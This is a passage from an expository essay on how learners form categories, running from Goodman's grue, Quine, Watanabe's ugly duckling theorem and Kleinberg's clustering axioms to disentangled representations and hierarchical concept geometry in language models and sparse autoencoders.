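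The problem also arises with ordinary words. In *Visual Categorization* (2026), Binxu Wang describes a learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be "bird versus fish" or "flies versus swims", and only a new case, such as a penguin, which is a bird that swims, shows which rule the learner is using.

Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in past predictions. He called such predicates entrenched, and "green" is much better entrenched than "grue". Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that this does not solve the riddle. Even if entrenchment works for adults with a shared language, it cannot help a newborn or an untrained network, because neither has made any predictions yet.

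A better reply, for a machine, appeals to its sensors. A camera with a channel for green light registers green directly, but it would also need a clock to detect grue. The camera therefore treats the two predicates differently, even though the language of logic does not. This solves the problem, but the preference for green comes from whoever built the camera, not from the emeralds. Titelbaum, in *Not Enough There There*, argues that any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence faces Goodman's problem, because evidence alone contains too little information to favour one conclusion over another. He adds that distinguishing natural properties like green from unnatural ones like grue does not help. A learner would still need a way to know which properties are natural, and its observations so far fit either answer.

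### Quine and the innate spacing of qualities

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine asked how animals manage to learn anything. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike to the animal, the reward would give it no reason to respond to one new stimulus rather than another. The animal must therefore have some sense of similarity before it learns anything, because it would need one to learn one. Quine called this sense an innate spacing of qualities.

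This claim is much weaker than the claim that animals have innate concepts. A creature can find red closer to pink than to blue without having a concept of colour. Quine thought natural selection had produced this sense of similarity, since animals whose sense of similarity led them to false expectations tended to die before they could reproduce. Wang describes evidence that monkeys also find some groupings more natural than others. They learned common categories within two or three days, but were slower when experimenters had assigned the pictures to two groups at random.

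Goodman's riddle also applies to Quine's appeal to natural selection. Before the date in the definition of grue, ancestors who grouped things by grue and bleen would have had just as many children as those who used green and blue. Natural selection therefore can't guarantee that our sense of similarity will go on working. Quine used biology only to explain why people's expectations have turned out well so far, and his answer does that well.

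The innate spacing does not have to be permanent. "Color is king in our innate quality space," Quine wrote, "but undistinguished in cosmic circles." Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestry or genes. Khalidi, in *Naturalizing Kinds*, gives the example of vertebrates, a word that originally covered animals with a spinal column. After biologists began to define the group by common descent, they included some animals that have none. Quine expected mature sciences to stop using the general notion of similarity altogether. Khalidi replies that scientists would still group things by the important properties they share, and that which properties are important depends partly on the science. In an example he takes from John Stuart Mill, zoologists sort fossils by family and geologists sort them by period.

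*Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints a passage in which Quine says that a person's sense of similarity changes as they grow up, and that they even develop more than one. A comment below the passage suggests that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves. If so, even less needs to be innate than Quine thought.

### Watanabe's ugly duckling

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe published the theorem behind Murphy and Medin's complaint that any two things are alike in endless ways. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

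Any two of the canary, salmon, oak and rose share the same number of predicates if every set of these items counts as a predicate, which is true of the items in the set and false of the others. Each item can be included or left out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets. If a set must contain both the canary and the salmon, only the oak and the rose can be included or left out, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such sets. The same reasoning applies to any other pair.

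| Pair | Sets that contain both |
|---|---|
| Canary and salmon | These two; these two and the oak; these two and the rose; all four |
| Canary and oak | These two; these two and the salmon; these two and the rose; all four |

The canary therefore has as much in common with the oak as with the salmon. Counting differences doesn't distinguish the pairs either. For any pair, four sets contain only the first item, four contain only the second, and four contain neither. Any formula that uses only these counts, including both of the formulas the numerical taxonomists used, must give all six pairs the same similarity. In general, *n* items have 2ⁿ sets, and any two items share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

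The original table of seven features did not produce this result because it left out most of the sets. "Grows" is the set of all four items, "moves" is the canary and the salmon, "has roots" is the oak and the rose, and each of the other four features is a set with one member. The nine of the 16 sets that have no column include "canary or oak" and "everything except the rose". Whoever wrote the table in effect gave seven predicates a weight of one and nine a weight of zero, and the similarity between the two animals results from that choice.

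Category utility, which seemed to answer Murphy and Medin, depends on the same choice. If all 16 sets become columns, every division of the four items into two groups has a category utility of exactly 1. Separating the animals from the plants then scores the same as grouping canary with oak and salmon with rose.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson responds to the argument by keeping all the properties and weighting them by how natural or important they are. The argument doesn't depend on people being able to define endlessly many predicates, since it works with four items and 16 sets. Blumson also thinks it often doesn't help to deny that every predicate corresponds to a real property. David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties formed with "and" but not with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that on this view each thing has at most one property,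 so no two different things resemble each other at all.

Weighting the sets can make the canary more similar to the salmon than to the oak, but the theorem offers no reason to prefer that weighting. If "canary or salmon" counts double and every other set counts once, the canary scores 5 with the salmon and 4 with the oak. Doubling "canary or oak" instead reverses the scores. This is in effect Goodman's riddle, with "canary or oak" in the role of "grue". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later proved a general theorem that covers both the grue emeralds and the ugly duckling.

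### Fodor's argument that no one learns a new concept

Fodor's argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) starts from the premise that people learn a concept by forming hypotheses about what falls under it and testing them against experience. To learn "bird", for example, a child must at some point try out a hypothesis of the form "something is a bird if and only if it is F", where F applies to exactly the right things. But a child who can think of F can already express the concept. Learning can therefore change which concepts someone uses and what they believe about them, but it can't let them think something they previously had no means of thinking.

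Fodor accepted that people build complex concepts, such as "flies and has no feathers", from simple ones. If most everyday concepts had definitions, few of them would need to be innate. But psychologists such as Rosch had found few definitions, and Fodor inferred that most everyday concepts are simple and therefore innate. In his view, experience triggers them without teaching them. Critics objected that evolution could hardly have equipped people with the concept of a carburettor.

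The psychologist Susan Carey gave the most detailed reply in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She argued that children build some new concepts by a process she called bootstrapping, and her main example was number words:

1. At about two, many children can recite "one, two, three" and so on, but the words mean little more to them than the words of a counting rhyme.
2. A child then learns what "one" means. Asked for one toy, she gives one, but asked for any other number she grabs a handful. Some months later she learns "two", and later still "three".
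3. At about three and a half or four, she notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one more object. She can now use counting to produce any number of toys within her list.

Carey argued that the abilities a child starts with cannot express "seven". One tracks individual objects, but only up to three or four. Another estimates larger quantities, but too roughly to separate seven from eight. The child also memorises a list of number words, which at first have meaning only through their order. They get the rest of their meaning from an analogy between this order and the sizes of sets.

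In a 2010 review, Fodor replied that a child who concludes "the next word means one more" must be able to think that thought before she can accept it. Georges Rey expanded on this in 2014, arguing that Carey's evidence concerns when children begin to show a concept, not when they became able to express it. He also returned to Goodman's riddle, because a few examples fit endlessly many analogies. Lance Rips and two colleagues had made a similar point in 2006, that the first few number words fit ordinary counting but also fit a system that starts again from the beginning after a certain number.

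Carey replied to Rey that learning can add new basic symbols to thought, and that her account shows how. A computer model from 2012 helps clarify the dispute. Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman gave a program some basic operations, such as comparing sets, moving to the next word in a list and applying a rule to its own output. The program searched for simple combinations of these that matched how parents use number words. It learned "one", "two" and "three" in turn and then jumped to the general rule, much as children do. It could also express number systems that return to the beginning after a certain point, but its bias toward simpler rules counted against them.

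In one sense the model supports Fodor, because it could express the counting rule from the beginning. But its designers did not give it the concept "seven", which it had to construct. Fodor's conclusion is true if "innate" covers everything a learner could in principle construct, but then we learn little from it about how a mind starts out. His argument does not show that "seven" or "carburettor" is innate in the narrower sense of being usable without any construction.

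The philosopher Cameron Buckner has also defended learning from experience, drawing on deep neural networks. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) he points out that empiricists such as Locke and Hume denied innate ideas but assumed that the mind starts with general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. He argues that modern networks have rough counterparts of these faculties, and that designers can build them in without building in concepts.

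His best example is Locke's puzzle of how someone could have a general idea of a triangle, which must cover triangles of every shape without having any particular shape itself. In an image network, some layers detect the same small patterns at every position, and others register that a pattern occurred without recording exactly where. After many such steps, the network responds in nearly the same way to triangles whose pixels have little in common. The designers' assumption that a pattern means the same wherever it appears is not specific to triangles. The network also learns by adjusting its connections, which does not look much like testing sentences in an inner language. A follower of Fodor can correctly reply that the design fixes which functions the network could ever compute, but this is again the weaker kind of innateness.

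### Kleinberg's three axioms

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, set aside the choice of features and assumed that the distances between items are already known. A clustering function takes these distances and returns a division of the items into groups. Kleinberg stated three requirements:

- **Scale invariance:** Multiplying all distances by the same number does not change the groups, so it makes no difference whether someone measures in miles or kilometres.
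- **Richness:** Every possible division is the result for some set of distances. *why i dont buy clustering axioms* (2009) describes this as having no bias that rules out a particular division.
- **Consistency:** If distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.

No function meets all three. To see why, suppose one did. By richness, there is a set of distances for which it puts the canary, salmon, oak and rose in four separate groups, and another set for which it divides them into animals and plants. Suppose no distance in the first set is greater than 10 and the smallest in the second is 1. If we multiply the second set by 10, the function must still return animals and plants, by scale invariance. But every distance is now at least 10, so none is smaller than it was in the first set. Since all the distances in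 the first set were between groups, consistency requires the function to return four separate groups for the new distances too, which contradicts the previous result.

Any two of the requirements are compatible. Single linkage, which keeps joining the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, can meet each pair if one changes the rule for stopping:

| When to stop joining | Requirement it fails |
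|---|---|
| When a fixed number of groups remains | Richness |
| When the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart | Scale invariance |
| When the nearest groups are further apart than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

Each stopping rule requires someone to decide how many groups there are, or how far apart two groups must be to count as separate, and the distances between data points do not determine that decision.

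Consistency is the least convincing requirement. Suppose each of the four items is 5 away from the others, and a program puts them all in one group. If the distances between canary and salmon and between oak and rose then shrink to 0.1, most people would see two groups. Consistency requires the program to keep them in one group, because distances within the group have only shrunk.

In 2008, Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman used this point to avoid the problem by applying the requirements to a score for how good a division is, instead of to the function that chooses one. In their version of consistency, shrinking distances within groups and stretching those between them must not lower a division's score. The score for two groups can then rise more than the score for a single group, so two groups can become the best answer. Ben-David and Ackerman showed that several reasonable scores meet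 all their requirements.

Clustering is therefore possible in the ordinary sense, and Kleinberg's theorem is weaker than its title suggests. But several scores meet the revised requirements, and they can disagree about which division is best, so someone still has to choose which score to use.

The result also changes if the method must produce a tree instead of a single division. In 2010 Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli proved that exactly one tree-building method, single linkage, meets a similar set of requirements. Like average linkage, it produces a tree whatever the data are like. It also tends to join distinct groups through a chain of intermediate items, so many people prefer other methods.

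### Rotating the factors

In the 2010s many researchers hoped that neural networks would learn good features on their own. A picture of a simple shape depends on a few factors, such as the shape's size and brightness. A representation is *disentangled* if each factor has its own number, so that changing only the size changes only one number. These researchers hoped that networks would learn such representations from unlabelled pictures if training encouraged the numbers to vary independently.

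Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough. Let *x* be the size of a shape and *y* its brightness, both measured from their averages, and suppose they vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Now describe each picture by two other numbers:

u = (x + y)/√2  and  v = (x − y)/√2

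This amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees and reversing one of them.

| Picture | x, y | u, v |
|---|---|---|
| Average shape | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Larger | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Brighter | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Larger and brighter | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

The probability of a picture depends only on *x*² + *y*², which always equals *u*² + *v*². So *u* and *v* follow the same bell curve as *x* and *y* and are also independent of each other. A program that draws pictures from size and brightness could draw the same pictures, equally often, from *u* and *v* by first converting them back to size and brightness. The collection of pictures therefore doesn't show which description is right, even though making a shape larger changes both *u* and *v*.

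Bell curves make the argument easy, but it does not depend on them. If size and brightness are spread evenly over a range, the possible pairs fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be 0. This dependence is why researchers can separate factors that do not follow bell curves if the data are weighted sums of them, as Pierre Comon showed in 1994. But a network can also bend the diamond back into a square. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent factors with a distribution smooth enough to have a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them all without changing that distribution.

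The theorem leaves open whether the networks in use happened to have helpful biases. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six methods, all variants of a network that compresses a picture into ten numbers and reconstructs it. Each variant added a different pressure towards independence among these numbers. The team trained 12,600 networks in total, using every method at six strengths of this pressure, from 50 random starting points, on seven collections of pictures whose true factors were known.

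The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. Researchers might still have used the methods if they could have recognised the good networks, but measures that need no labels, such as the error in reconstructing pictures, did not reliably identify them. Settings chosen using labels did at least as well as a randomly chosen network in 80.7% of trials on the same pictures and the same measure of success. This fell to 59.3% on different pictures, and to 54.9% when the measure was also different.

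Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that better separation helped later learning from few examples. They acknowledge that this finding is less secure, because few of the networks separated the factors well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

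### What makes the factors recoverable

The rotation argument assumes that the learner sees separate pictures in no particular order. An animal or a robot usually has more information than that. Researchers call a description identifiable if data of a given kind determine it, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the numbers or changing their units. They have found several kinds of data that make the underlying factors identifiable, even when the data are complicated functions of those factors.

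In 2016, Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka used changes over time to recover the sources. Suppose that size and brightness both have a variance of 1 in the morning, and that the variance of size rises to 4 in the afternoon. Size and brightness remain independent, but the correlation between *u* and *v* rises from 0 to 0.6, which shows that *u* and *v* are mixtures. Hyvärinen and Morioka trained a network to identify which part of a recording each observation came from, and proved that with enough parts that differ in the right way, the network recovers the sources up to simple transformations. Hyvärinen and others later showed that another variable, such as the sound that accompanies a picture, can be used instead of time.

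Interventions provide similar information. If someone holds the size of a shape fixed and lets its brightness vary, *x* stops changing but *u* and *v* both continue to change. In 2023 Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a learner can recover the factors and the causal links between them from two different interventions on each factor, even if it is not told which factor each intervention affected. This is encouraging for agents that can act on their surroundings, although few real actions change exactly one thing.

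A learner can also compare two views of a scene. If only the size of a shape differs between two pictures, one number changes in the correct description and two change in the rotated one. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner needs to know only how many factors changed, not which ones. In their experiments, networks reliably separated the factors using such pairs, and the resulting representations were useful for several later tasks. The poor results of 2018 were therefore partly due to the kind of data used.

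Many image networks learn from pairs of images that designers make by cropping or recolouring a picture. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, this training separates what the alterations leave unchanged from what they change. For instance, if designers recolour every picture, training does little to make the network represent the yellow of a canary.

Recent results apply to more ordinary training, but their conclusions are weaker. In 2025 Patrik Reizinger and colleagues proved that networks trained to classify images in the standard way can recover the factors behind the data if the members of each class cluster in a suitable way. Yuhang Liu and colleagues proved something similar for language models that year. If hidden concepts generate text and the text meets certain conditions on its variety, predicting the next word produces representations closely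 related to the probabilities of those concepts. Both results hold only up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation, so the network has the information about size and brightness but may still represent it as *u* and *v*. Also in 2025, Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can make almost the same predictions from quite different representations.

All of these theorems show what a learner can recover if the data arose in a certain way. A learner that relies on one must assume that its data did, because nobody can fully check this outside artificial collections of pictures. If Ann always photographs on sunny days, for example, then photographer and weather change together, and a method that needs them to change separately will not distinguish them.

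### Some bias, but not necessarily a tree

Even a learner that recovered every factor would not yet have categories. Size and brightness vary continuously, so a learner that knows them still has to decide where "large" begins. Like clusters, the factors also come without is-a relations or rules. The positive results therefore concern the features a learner uses to describe things, and any ontology would still have to be built from them.

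The impossibility results show that a learner needs some bias, but not that someone must write its ontology by hand. A sensor for green light is enough to make a learner prefer "green" to "grue", and unequal weights on a few predicates make the canary more similar to the salmon than to the oak. A distance threshold gives a definite clustering, and a change in variance between morning and afternoon separates size from brightness. None of these biases contains a category such as "animal" or places one category under another. A tree of concepts would also settle which categories to use, but the proofs require far less. Only Fodor's argument concludes that a learner must begin with concepts, and it depends on the doubtful premise that all learning is hypothesis testing.

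However, the proofs do not show that a weak bias will produce the categories people want. For example, a learner biased towards strong patterns can sort Ann's and Ben's photographs by photographer before it separates animals from plants. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular learner's biases suit a particular world.

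## Categories and is-a relations in language models, 2013–2026

Language models are a large-scale experiment of this kind. They learn from text that mentions canaries, birds and animals, and sometimes states how they are related, without being given a table of features or a list of categories. A model might therefore acquire a taxonomy in its word vectors, or show one only in its answers to questions. Researchers have found evidence of taxonomies in both the vectors and the answers, though the two don't always agree.

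### Word vectors from counts

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a small neural network that turns each word into a vector. Training moves a window a few words wide through a text. It adjusts the vectors to increase the dot product for each pair of words in the window and decrease it for pairs picked at random. After training on billions of words, the network has similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. Arithmetic on the vectors also solves some analogies. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

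A year later Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what this training approximates. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word *i*, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together. If the two words occur independently, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. When the vectors are long enough and training has finished, the dot product of a word's vector and its neighbour's is log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) minus a constant. So word2vec compresses a table of how often words appear near each other, and whatever its vectors contain about canaries was already in the counts for "canary".

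*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, starts from a close relative of this quantity, the normalised co-occurrence matrix:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never occur together. It cannot exceed 2. Word vectors can be computed from the matrix's eigenvectors without training a network. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the words that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. A word's vector lists its value in each of the strongest patterns, multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue. These patterns resemble the modes that Saxe and colleagues found in a table of living things, but here no one has chosen any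 features.

### How a tree gets into the counts

Nava and Wyart counted pairs of nouns up to 16 words apart in the English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. They kept 11,735 nouns that they could match to a single meaning in WordNet, and measured the distance between two nouns by the number of is-a links separating them. On average, co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with this distance *d*:

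f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The formula gives 0.57 for a noun and its immediate parent, which means they occur together 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. Each additional link removes about 71% of the value. Siblings such as bird and fish, which are two links apart, get 0.17, or about 1.2 times chance, and at four links the value is close to zero.

If co-occurrence depended only on distance and every branch of the tree had the same shape, the vectors would have to reflect the tree. Nava and Wyart illustrate this with seven words. "Organism" is above "plant" and "animal", "plant" is above "flower" and "tree", and "animal" is above "bird" and "fish". Their formula gives the following patterns for these words.

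| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words, with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Three patterns that contrast general words with specific ones | 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06 |

The first pattern does not separate the branches. In the second, flower and tree have the same positive value, bird and fish have the same negative value, and organism has 0.

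The proof that such patterns must appear relies on symmetry. One such pattern is positive for "flower", equally negative for "tree" and 0 elsewhere. "Bird" is four links from both, so their contributions to it cancel, as they do at "plant", which is one link from each. Multiplying the pattern by the matrix therefore only rescales it. In larger hierarchies, each split likewise has its own patterns, which the matrix does not mix with those of other splits.

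The strongest pattern for a broad split in the tree is at least as strong as the strongest pattern for a narrower one, provided that co-occurrence decreases with distance. This is because the matrix for a narrow split is the upper-left corner of the matrix for a broader one, and enlarging a symmetric matrix in this way never reduces its largest eigenvalue. Shortening the vectors by dropping weak patterns therefore removes the difference between birds and fish before the difference between animals and plants.

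Real words are noisier than this. Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 under each of 21 starting concepts, and compared the strongest patterns in the actual vectors with those the theory predicts. The word2vec-style vectors matched the predictions much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. The output vectors, which a language model uses in its last step to score each possible next word, also matched well in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, the match was still better than chance but much weaker.

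The test favoured the theory in some ways. Nava and Wyart discarded ambiguous words, such as "bass", gave each concept a single parent, and used only parts of WordNet where they found perfectly regular trees. Their distance measure is symmetrical, so a high count for "bird" and "animal" does not show which word is more general. That information has to come from the weaker patterns that contrast general words with specific ones.

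### An animal, plus whatever makes it a bird

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reached a similar geometry from the opposite direction, by asking what a vector for "animal" would have to do. In its last step, a model multiplies its vector for the text so far by each word's output vector, and a higher product makes the word more likely. Adding an "animal" vector to the text's vector should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour parrots over dogs, or it would be a vector for something narrower. "Parrot" and "dog" must therefore have the same product with the "animal" vector, so the difference between birds and mammals is orthogonal (at a right angle) to it.

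On this account, the vector for a specific concept is the vector for the general one plus an orthogonal component. In three dimensions, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "fish" (2, 0, 1). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with "animal" is 0.

Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. They first whitened Gemma's output vectors, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. Then they estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and found that it also separated the remaining words from random ones. Adding the vector leading from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of a reptile against a mammal changed by only −0.06 on average, although individual pairs of words typically moved by about 1 in either direction.

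*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of an earlier version of this work, describes the original results in its abstract as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and whitening pushes vectors further apart. With a vocabulary of six words and vectors of six dimensions, whitening would make all the words exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. The critique reports much the same geometry for categories filled with random objects, for untrained vectors, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

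The published version has stronger controls. The orthogonality disappears when a randomly chosen concept replaces the true parent. It initially remains when the vectors are shuffled among the words, because every word for a mammal is also on the list of words for animals, and this overlap alone produces right angles. When Park and colleagues instead drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The critics were right about much of the early evidence, but some of the orthogonality does depend on what the words mean.

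However, this near-orthogonality need not depend on anything specific to language models. Nava and Wyart ran the same test on artificial vectors built from their formula for co-occurrence, and again found near-orthogonality for true parents but not for random ones. The pattern can therefore arise without any pressure on the model to keep "animal" separate from the choice between bird and fish.

### Geometry and use

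Both accounts predict nearly orthogonal vectors in Gemma, so finding more of them cannot settle which is right. Park and colleagues' ideal concepts are exactly orthogonal, while the co-occurrence vectors are slightly off even without noise, but real vectors are probably too noisy to show the difference. The co-occurrence account also predicted the geometry of simpler word vectors and the order of the splits, which counts in its favour.

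A better test would use text in which the words near an animal's name don't match its stated category. The word "dolphin" appears in sentences with "fish", "net" and "boat", but reference books classify dolphins as mammals. Researchers could train small models on artificial texts that contain the same statements about which animals are mammals and differ only in which words appear near one another. If the models' vectors vary with the nearby words, co-occurrence is the better explanation, but if they match the stated categories, the models must be doing more than tracking co-occurrence.

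The accounts could also both be true, since one concerns how the geometry arises and the other what it would be useful for. Neither establishes that a model uses the geometry. Word2vec, for example, has it but performs no inference. Showing that a model uses it requires changing the relevant part of the model's representation and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchical relations in the inner layers of four models. For each kind of thing, such as places or organisms, they fitted a linear map from an item's vector to its parent's. They fitted the maps on some branches of the hierarchy and tested them on others, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting them on the other continents. They first checked whether the map identified the right parent. Then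 they subtracted the direction for the true parent, added the direction for a different parent, and checked whether the model now preferred the new one.

| Model | Right parent identified | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

Changes of the same size in random directions almost never worked in Llama 3.1 8B, so the directions being tested influence answers, at least in the Llama models. In Qwen3 14B, a researcher can read off an organism's parent most of the time, but the model seems to produce its answer largely in some other way.

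The linear map for Llama 3.1 8B also placed the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans, but then among fish instead of mammals. Sakata and colleagues had kept only items that the model classified correctly in multiple-choice questions, so the error apparently came from the map rather than the model. One example proves little, but one would expect this mistake from vectors that reflect which words appear together.

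### Reading out a model's own categories

All of these tests look in a model for categories that people wrote down. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an argument that models can develop new concepts that do not match existing ontologies. If so, tests against WordNet underrate the models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find a model's categories without starting from such a list.

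A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the internal vectors of the first. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the vector has dimensions, and must rebuild each vector *x* as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector, *f* lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and *S* is a penalty that grows as more entries are active or as they become stronger. The number λ sets how much few entries matter compared with accuracy. Afterwards, researchers look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a name. The method assumes that a model packs many concepts into one vector as overlapping directions, of which only a few apply to any one piece of text.

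Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain each of the model's "true" features exactly once. That would give the vocabulary of an emergent ontology, though not its relations. Feature splitting was the first reason to doubt this. Where a small dictionary has one entry for mathematics, a larger one may have separate entries for algebra and geometry. This resembles moving down a taxonomy and is not a serious problem in itself, but it means that whoever chooses the dictionary's size also chooses how finely it divides the world, much like someone deciding where to cut a clustering tree.

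Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries only repeated what the smaller dictionary already had, but others improved its reconstructions, so they must have captured information it lacked. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-entry dictionary had nothing similar.

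Larger dictionaries also fuse concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine entries, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one, and the penalty favours this even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another sparse autoencoder on the dictionary's own entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. The decomposition is rough, since these parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries. Even so, it is hard to see how any single size could be correct if small dictionaries omit concepts and large ones combine them.

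### How the penalty hides is-a relations

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the most serious defect for anyone looking for a taxonomy, in which a specific dictionary entry absorbs a general one. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one entry seemed to mean "starts with S". It responded to most words beginning with that letter, but not to "short". A separate entry for "short" responded instead, and it contained some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" entry no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

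The same thing would happen with canaries. Suppose the directions for "animal" and "canary" each have length 1 and are at right angles. Text about a canary then activates both entries at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the dictionary replaces its "canary" entry with one that points along the sum of the two directions, that entry alone rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. But the "animal" entry must then stay inactive for canaries, and a person reading the dictionary might conclude that the model does not represent canaries as animals.

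Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair and nowhere else. This is a problem because is-a relations have the same structure, as every canary is an animal. The method therefore tends to hide general categories where the relation holds without exception. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the size or the penalty did not eliminate it.

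### Different seeds, and what has changed since

Even when a dictionary's size is fixed, its entries depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds. A popular newer design, which fixes the number of active entries, was less stable than an older one.

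That figure makes the method look worse than it is. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each entry was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The entries that recurred carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the next word. The others mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, and each made little difference. In an artificial example, the autoencoders found the same small subspace every time but drew different axes through it. The same difficulty arose with size and brightness, where the data determined the plane but not the axes.

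Several designs from 2025 build a hierarchy into the dictionary. In Matryoshka autoencoders, the first few entries have to rebuild the vectors on their own, then a larger set that includes them does the same, and so on. A small set has no room for an entry for canaries, so its "animal" entry has to respond to them. Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that this greatly reduces absorption, though it also makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Another design gives each general entry its own small dictionary of more specific ones. It follows a suggestion by Park and colleagues, who had noted that "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are hard to separate because they point in similar directions, while "animal" and "whatever distinguishes a bird from other animals" point in different directions and are easier to separate.

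These designs find more sensible categories because their builders assumed that categories come in levels, much as Kemp and Tenenbaum supplied the forms for their model. Someone must also choose the sizes of the nested sets. A hierarchy in such a dictionary is therefore weaker evidence of a hierarchy in the language model than the same hierarchy in a plain dictionary would be.

### Programs that draft an ontology from text

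People have also tried to extract is-a relations from text by searching for phrases that state them. In 1992 Marti Hearst identified several such phrases. In "birds such as canaries and robins", the words before "such as" name the general category and the words after it name specific ones. "Canaries and other birds" works in the same way. Hearst searched an encyclopedia of 8.6 million words for "such as" and, after setting aside complicated phrases, obtained 152 relations. In 106 of them both words were in WordNet, and WordNet already contained 61 of those relations. The rest were a mixture of mistakes and useful additions. Unlike clustering, the method shows which category is more general, but it finds few relations because writers seldom tell their readers that a canary is a bird.

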